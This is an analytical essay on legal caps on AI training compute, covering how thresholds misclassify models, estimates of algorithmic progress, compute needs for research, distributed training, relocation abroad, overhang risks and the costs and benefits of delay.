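Of the compute thresholds in use, the one in the US Treasury's investment rule comes closest to a cap. The rule bars Americans from making certain investments in Chinese companies that develop AI systems trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Unlike a cap, it does not forbid the training itself, so a Chinese company with other sources of money can still train the model.

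How accurate a cap needs to be depends on its purpose. A government that wants to slow the whole field does not have to separate dangerous models from harmless ones, and it may accept some misclassification. But if it wants to prevent a particular dangerous capability, every weakness in compute as a proxy for that capability makes the cap less suitable.

If the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations had been a worldwide cap on training compute since 2023, Meta could not have legally trained Llama 3.1 405B, a model that many researchers used and that has caused no known catastrophe. DeepSeek could still have legally trained R1, which was much better at mathematics than Meta's model. Lowering the cap to 10^24 would have stopped R1, but it would also have stopped Falcon 180B, which the much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed.

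Developers would also respond more strongly to a cap than to a reporting duty. A company can meet a reporting duty by filing the report, so it has little reason to redesign its models to stay under the threshold. Under a cap, companies could improve their models only through what the cap did not count, so they would have strong reason to invest in inference, better data, and distillation from models trained before the cap. The cap would therefore make training compute a worse guide to capability.

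Setting the cap relative to the largest existing training run would not help. A cap equal to the record would limit all developers to whatever size the leader had already reached. If the cap were twice the record, it would rise with each new record, and ten successive doublings could take runs to about a thousand times the original size.

The EU can correct its threshold when it misclassifies a model. The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. Both can happen after release, when the model is available for testing. The Commission has also left its figure unchanged since 2023 without great harm. A mistaken threshold creates some paperwork for a company, or leaves a dangerous model with less supervision than it needs. A cap that is too low, by contrast, prevents a useful model from existing, so nobody can test whether it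 would have been safe. A cap that is too high lets a company lawfully train a dangerous model, and lowering the cap afterwards will not recall copies of that model.

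## What a cap would do to AI progress

A cap on compute does not directly stop developers from improving their algorithms and data. Its effect on AI progress therefore depends on how fast developers make these improvements and whether they can keep making them without more compute.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a rough breakdown of what drives AI progress. Computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year and spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, so the largest training runs use roughly four times as much compute each year. Algorithmic progress contributes another factor of about three, so effective compute grows about 11-fold a year. Effective compute is the compute a developer would have needed to get the same result with the old methods.

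If a law froze the size of training runs, only the factor of three would remain, and progress that now takes a year would take about 2.2 years. This estimate rests on two doubtful assumptions, that the factor of three is right and that the freeze would leave it unchanged.

### How fast algorithms improve

The threefold estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers only the pre-training (the initial training on large amounts of text) of models from 2012 to 2023.

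Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at a factor of six. They placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using scores from 38 benchmarks, and fitted this relationship:

*capability = k × log(training FLOP) + b*

*k* measures how much capability rises with compute when the method stays the same, and was estimated from three families of Meta's Llama models. *b* rises as methods improve. With *k* at 0.168 and *b* rising by 0.297 a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year. This factor is very sensitive to *k*, and is 4 using the Llama 2 family alone but 20 using the Llama 3.1 family.

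The highest estimates come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also drafted the treaty with a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least compute that any model had used to reach each of several levels of capability, and measures how quickly that amount fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall is 16-fold a year, and an average that weights the levels by the analyst's judgement is 60-fold.

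These estimates differ partly because they cover different years and stages of training. MIRI's figures include improvements made after pre-training, such as teaching models to reason at length. They also measure catch-up, meaning how little compute a developer needs to reach a capability that someone else has already reached. Catching up is easier than getting there first because a developer can copy published methods or train on a stronger model's answers. Even estimates that agree may not support one another. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that several well-known figures of three- to fourfold a year measure different things.

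*The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI essay by a researcher who worked on some of these estimates, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

Suppose a capability needs 10^26 FLOP today and a law caps training runs at 10^25. The time until the capability fits under the cap is:

*years = log(compute needed today ÷ cap) ÷ log(yearly rate of progress)*

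| Yearly rate | Source | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough | Time until 10^24 FLOP is enough | Time for a year's progress if runs stay at today's size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 25 months | 4.2 years | 2.2 years |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues | 15 months | 2.6 years | 1.7 years |
| 10× | Epoch AI | 12 months | 2.0 years | 1.6 years |
| 16× | MIRI, median | 10 months | 1.7 years | 1.5 years |
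| 60× | MIRI, weighted | 7 months | 1.1 years | 1.3 years |

A cap fixed at a tenth of the compute a capability requires today would keep that capability out of reach for between seven months and two years. Lowering the cap to a hundredth would only double the delay.

The last column assumes that training runs would otherwise have kept growing about fourfold a year. Ho and colleagues provide a rough check on that column. The best models gained 0.55 points a year on their scale, and Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone would have added about 0.3. By that measure, a freeze would leave a little over half the present pace, although their range for algorithms runs from 0.1 to 0.5.

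The fastest catch-up rates might not continue under a worldwide cap, because some of the compute savings come from distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Under a cap, nobody could train larger models with new capabilities for others to learn from.

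### Would algorithms improve more slowly too?

Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a cap might also slow algorithmic progress. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, examined how much compute past ideas had needed. He catalogued 36 pre-training improvements used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, he used the original research paper to estimate the total FLOP of its experiments and the speed of the hardware.

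The Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 improvements took almost no computation. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a way of dividing a model's memory among many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s to develop.

Barnett then counted how many of the improvements would have been possible under two kinds of cap.

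| Simulated cap | Limit | Improvements still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Total operations | The compute used to train GPT-2 in 2019, about 2 × 10^21 FLOP | About half |
| Hardware | Eight H100s | About half |

Both limits are extremely strict. A single server with eight H100s can perform 2 × 10^21 FLOP in a week, and MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone keep 16 of these chips without monitoring. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically unless they are very tight.

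The study could be wrong in either direction. It leaves out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and the private research of companies such as OpenAI, so the real requirements were probably higher. But researchers with less compute would also have used it more carefully. The FLOP used in experiments is also growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median improvement in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, so a cap that would have allowed most past research could block much future research.

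Barnett counts improvements but does not measure how much compute each one saves. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did so in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models with and without particular improvements. Most saved less than half the compute, and all those tested together reduced it by less than a factor of ten. The big exception was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

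Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate this trend to the training runs of 2023 and estimate the Transformer's advantage there at about 350-fold. They add a 3.7-fold gain from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, and this gain also grows with scale. Together, the two changes make up 88% of the efficiency gain they can account for, measured on a logarithmic scale. They warn that limits on compute, including legal ones, may therefore slow algorithmic progress substantially.

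The two studies are compatible. The Transformer took little compute to invent, so Barnett's caps would have allowed it, but most of its value appeared only when developers built much larger models. Under a freeze at today's scale, developers would keep the gains they already have, and a new design as good as the Transformer could still bring a large gain. But the advantages of existing methods would no longer grow each year, and some improvements would be harder to recognise because they look unimpressive in small tests.

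The extrapolation is uncertain because the experiments used less than 10^18 FLOP, and Epoch AI points out that it extends the results across about five further orders of magnitude of compute. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on training data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, by Patel and Han (2026), compares model designs and datasets from 2019 with much newer ones in small-scale tests and finds that better data contributed more than better designs. Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that most progress from 2019 to 2024 came from better data engineering. If that conclusion is even partly true, a cap would slow progress less, because filtering text takes far less compute than training a frontier model.

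### Can researchers replace compute?

A company short of compute could hire more researchers, or use AI systems as researchers, to choose its experiments more carefully. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well this works. They describe research effort with a standard economic formula, in which *K* is research compute, *L* is researchers' labour and *γ* is the weight on compute:

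*effort = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))*

The important number is *σ*, which measures how easily labour can replace compute. If it is above 1, labour can make up for missing compute. If it is below 1, extra labour helps less and less when compute is fixed. Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek adjusted their mix of staff and chips as wages and chip prices changed between 2014 and 2024.

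Two versions of the model gave opposite answers. When the input is raw compute, *σ* is 2.58, so labour is a good substitute. When the input is the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, *σ* is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all. The study has only 27 observations and assumes that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, so it cannot settle the question.

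The second version of the model measures experiments by dividing research compute by the size of a frontier training run. This implies that if a law capped the size of runs but let companies keep buying chips, they could run more and more experiments at the permitted size. A limit on the total number of chips would not allow this.

Automated research could weaken the labour constraint long before AI can do everything. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives an upper bound for a situation in which AI can perform a share *α* of research tasks, humans must do the rest, and effective compute is unlimited:

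*greatest research capacity = human labour ÷ (1 − α)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))*

Here *σ* measures how easily one research task can replace another. If *σ* is 0.5, research capacity can grow up to fourfold when AI does half of the tasks, and up to a hundredfold when AI does 90%. At that point a shortage of staff would hardly limit research, and the compute available for experiments would matter more.

### A forecast with slower compute growth

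METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, tracks their time horizon. This is the length of software task that a system completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes people. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how this measure would change if compute grew more slowly.

Their model assumes that algorithms improve through experiments, which need compute, and that new ideas may become harder to find. Both compute and time horizons grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which in this model means that one growth rate is proportional to the other:

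*future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth*

If compute growth halves, so does growth in the time horizon. Allowing for the contribution of human researchers reduces the drop to about 45%.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In the resulting forecast, AI systems that complete month-long tasks half the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and systems that complete them 80% of the time arrive seven years later than on the existing trend. The delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability is two years, but it grows to seven if extra compute brings diminishing returns.

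This forecast was about slower spending, but a cap on all research and training compute would have the same effect in the model. A complete freeze would be more severe than any of the simulated scenarios. Algorithms would keep improving, but by a smaller percentage each year.

The forecast's dates are less reliable than its estimates of delay. It starts from a trend of time horizons doubling every seven months, but Ho and colleagues cite evidence that the doubling time fell to about four months in 2024. The model also excludes a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms so quickly that a shortage of compute no longer slows their progress. If that is possible, the estimated delays could be far too long.

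### Moving chips from customers to training

A freeze on construction or new chips would still let companies devote more of their existing chips to a single training run. OpenAI has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Half of them, training a single model for 90 days at 8-bit precision, could perform about 5 × 10^27 FLOP. If the company's largest run so far took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, it could train a model with ten times as much compute without adding any chips. That equals about 20 months of growth at the usual rate, with training compute increasing fourfold each year.

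A freeze on hardware might not affect the largest training runs for a year or more, because a company could move chips from serving customers to training. It would have to turn away customers during the run, and it could make this switch only once. Customers would notice the freeze much sooner. A ceiling on training runs would instead push chips towards serving customers and running experiments.

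### Training across distant sites

Few companies have a million chips in one building, so a very large training run may have to use several sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two ways of doing this. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates data centres in different places, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5. In decentralised training, many participants contribute chips over the internet, and nobody has central control.

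Both usually give each site its own copy of the model and a share of the data, then merge the results. Newer methods need as little as a five-hundredth of the usual communication. The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, at sites that exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. Such infrequent traffic could also make a secret training run harder to detect.

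Training INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a six-hundredth of the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B. Kryś and colleagues report that the decentralised models trained by mid-2025 did worse than other models of similar size. The immediate threat to a cap comes from large companies, which can use distributed training to get around limits on the size or power supply of any one site.

These methods change where the chips are but do not reduce the number a developer needs, so a limit on one company's total compute, or on the FLOP in a training run, still applies if regulators count every site. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters and asking internet providers to look for suspicious transfers, but accepts that skilled operators might disguise the transfers.

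### Building abroad

Nobody appears to have systematically tracked where blocked data centres end up. The best-known case is Singapore's pause on new data centres from 2019 to 2022. Many developers turned to the neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor, which had roughly 10 MW of data-centre capacity in 2021. By 2024 it had more than 1,000 MW running, under construction or planned. Land and power are also cheaper in Johor, so the pause explains only part of this growth.

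Other countries can build quickly when their governments want it. The Stargate project in the United Arab Emirates, announced in May 2025, was due to switch on its first 200 MW in 2026. China added more than 400,000 MW of generating capacity in 2024 alone, mostly solar and wind. China's main constraint is access to advanced chips.

Replacing all the construction in the United States would be much harder. If the world's stock of 20 million H100-equivalents grew 3.3-fold in a year, it would gain 46 million. The US share, at 72%, would be 33 million, about six times all the AI compute now outside the country. At the Abilene site's ratio of power to compute, that share would need about 27,000 MW of IT power. A sudden US freeze on construction would probably slow the world's growth in compute for at least a year or two, even if every unused chip could be sent abroad.

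Frontier training could move abroad much sooner than the rest of the industry, because one foreign site with a million H100-equivalents would be enough. American companies could build that site themselves unless a rule like the export clause in S. 4214 stopped them. A national freeze could therefore reduce the supply of ordinary AI services more than it slowed development of the most advanced models.

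### What happens when a cap ends

Some opponents of a pause argue that it would create an overhang, meaning unused capacity that developers could exploit all at once when the pause ends. Suppose a law holds training runs at 10^26 FLOP for three years, during which companies keep buying chips to serve customers. If runs would otherwise have grown fourfold a year, the companies would end up with enough hardware for runs 64 times the old limit. Improvements that would have arrived over three years could then arrive within months, leaving safety researchers and regulators less time to respond to each one.

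The findings of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the jump could be even larger. Researchers confined to smaller models might discover methods that help larger models more, and the full effect would appear only after the cap ended.

Supporters of a pause can reply that the jump would at most return AI to roughly where it would have been anyway, after three extra years of preparation. They would be wrong only if the cap had led researchers to better methods than they would otherwise have found. That is possible, since researchers with less compute have more reason to look for efficient methods, but the cap seems more likely to slow research overall.

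The size of the overhang also depends on what the law limits. A cap on chips leaves no surplus hardware, so developers would have to buy and install more chips after the cap ended. A ceiling on training runs leaves a large surplus, but the government could raise the ceiling gradually. Doubling it every six months would spread a 64-fold increase over three years. A fixed expiry date is riskier, because every company can prepare for the same day.

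### What delay costs and what it might buy

A freeze on chips would affect customers first. Demand for AI services would continue to grow while supply did not, so prices would rise or companies would ration access. A ceiling on training would leave existing services running but delay better ones. The losses would be greatest if governments did not trust their monitoring. *The Closing Window* suggests that governments might then have to switch chips off altogether and lose the benefits of existing models too.

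Investment would also fall, at least for a time. Companies could make up much of the spending later, but builders and chipmakers would lose income immediately.

Universities would be badly placed to compete for scarce chips. Renting eight H100s for a year costs about $140,000 at $2 an hour each. If the price tripled, a grant of that size would pay for only four months. This would hurt safety research as well as capabilities research, so a government might want to reserve some computing capacity for safety work.

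The largest costs and benefits are the most speculative. Epoch AI notes that people who expect an explosion in AI capability variously predict the elimination of most cancers and the extinction of humanity. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, so delaying a cure by even a year would be a terrible cost. An irreversible catastrophe would be far worse. A simple test for whether a delay is worthwhile is:

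*reduction in the chance of catastrophe × loss from catastrophe > cost of delay*

If a year's delay cost 1% of one year's world output, and a catastrophe would cost the equivalent of ten years of output, the delay would have to reduce the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile. That sounds easy to achieve, and the required reduction would be even smaller for extinction. But a delay could also increase the danger, for example if it let a less careful developer take the lead or ended in a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

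*The Closing Window* argues for acting early. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but it can run on a few. The parameters of the largest open models, about one terabyte, fit on an ordinary hard drive, and no government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy. Delay is therefore worth most before anyone has trained a dangerous model. Barnett also expects that governments would need some restrictions on research to delay AI by more than a few months, because algorithmic progress is almost impossible to reverse.

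Researchers, companies and governments would also have to use the extra time well, and some of the most useful work is slow. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure meter for counting a chip's operations might take 18 months to four years to develop. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a cap set at a tenth of the compute that a capability requires today would delay that capability just long enough to develop the meter in 18 months. If they improve sixtyfold a year, the capability could be built under the cap about a year before the earliest date for the meter.
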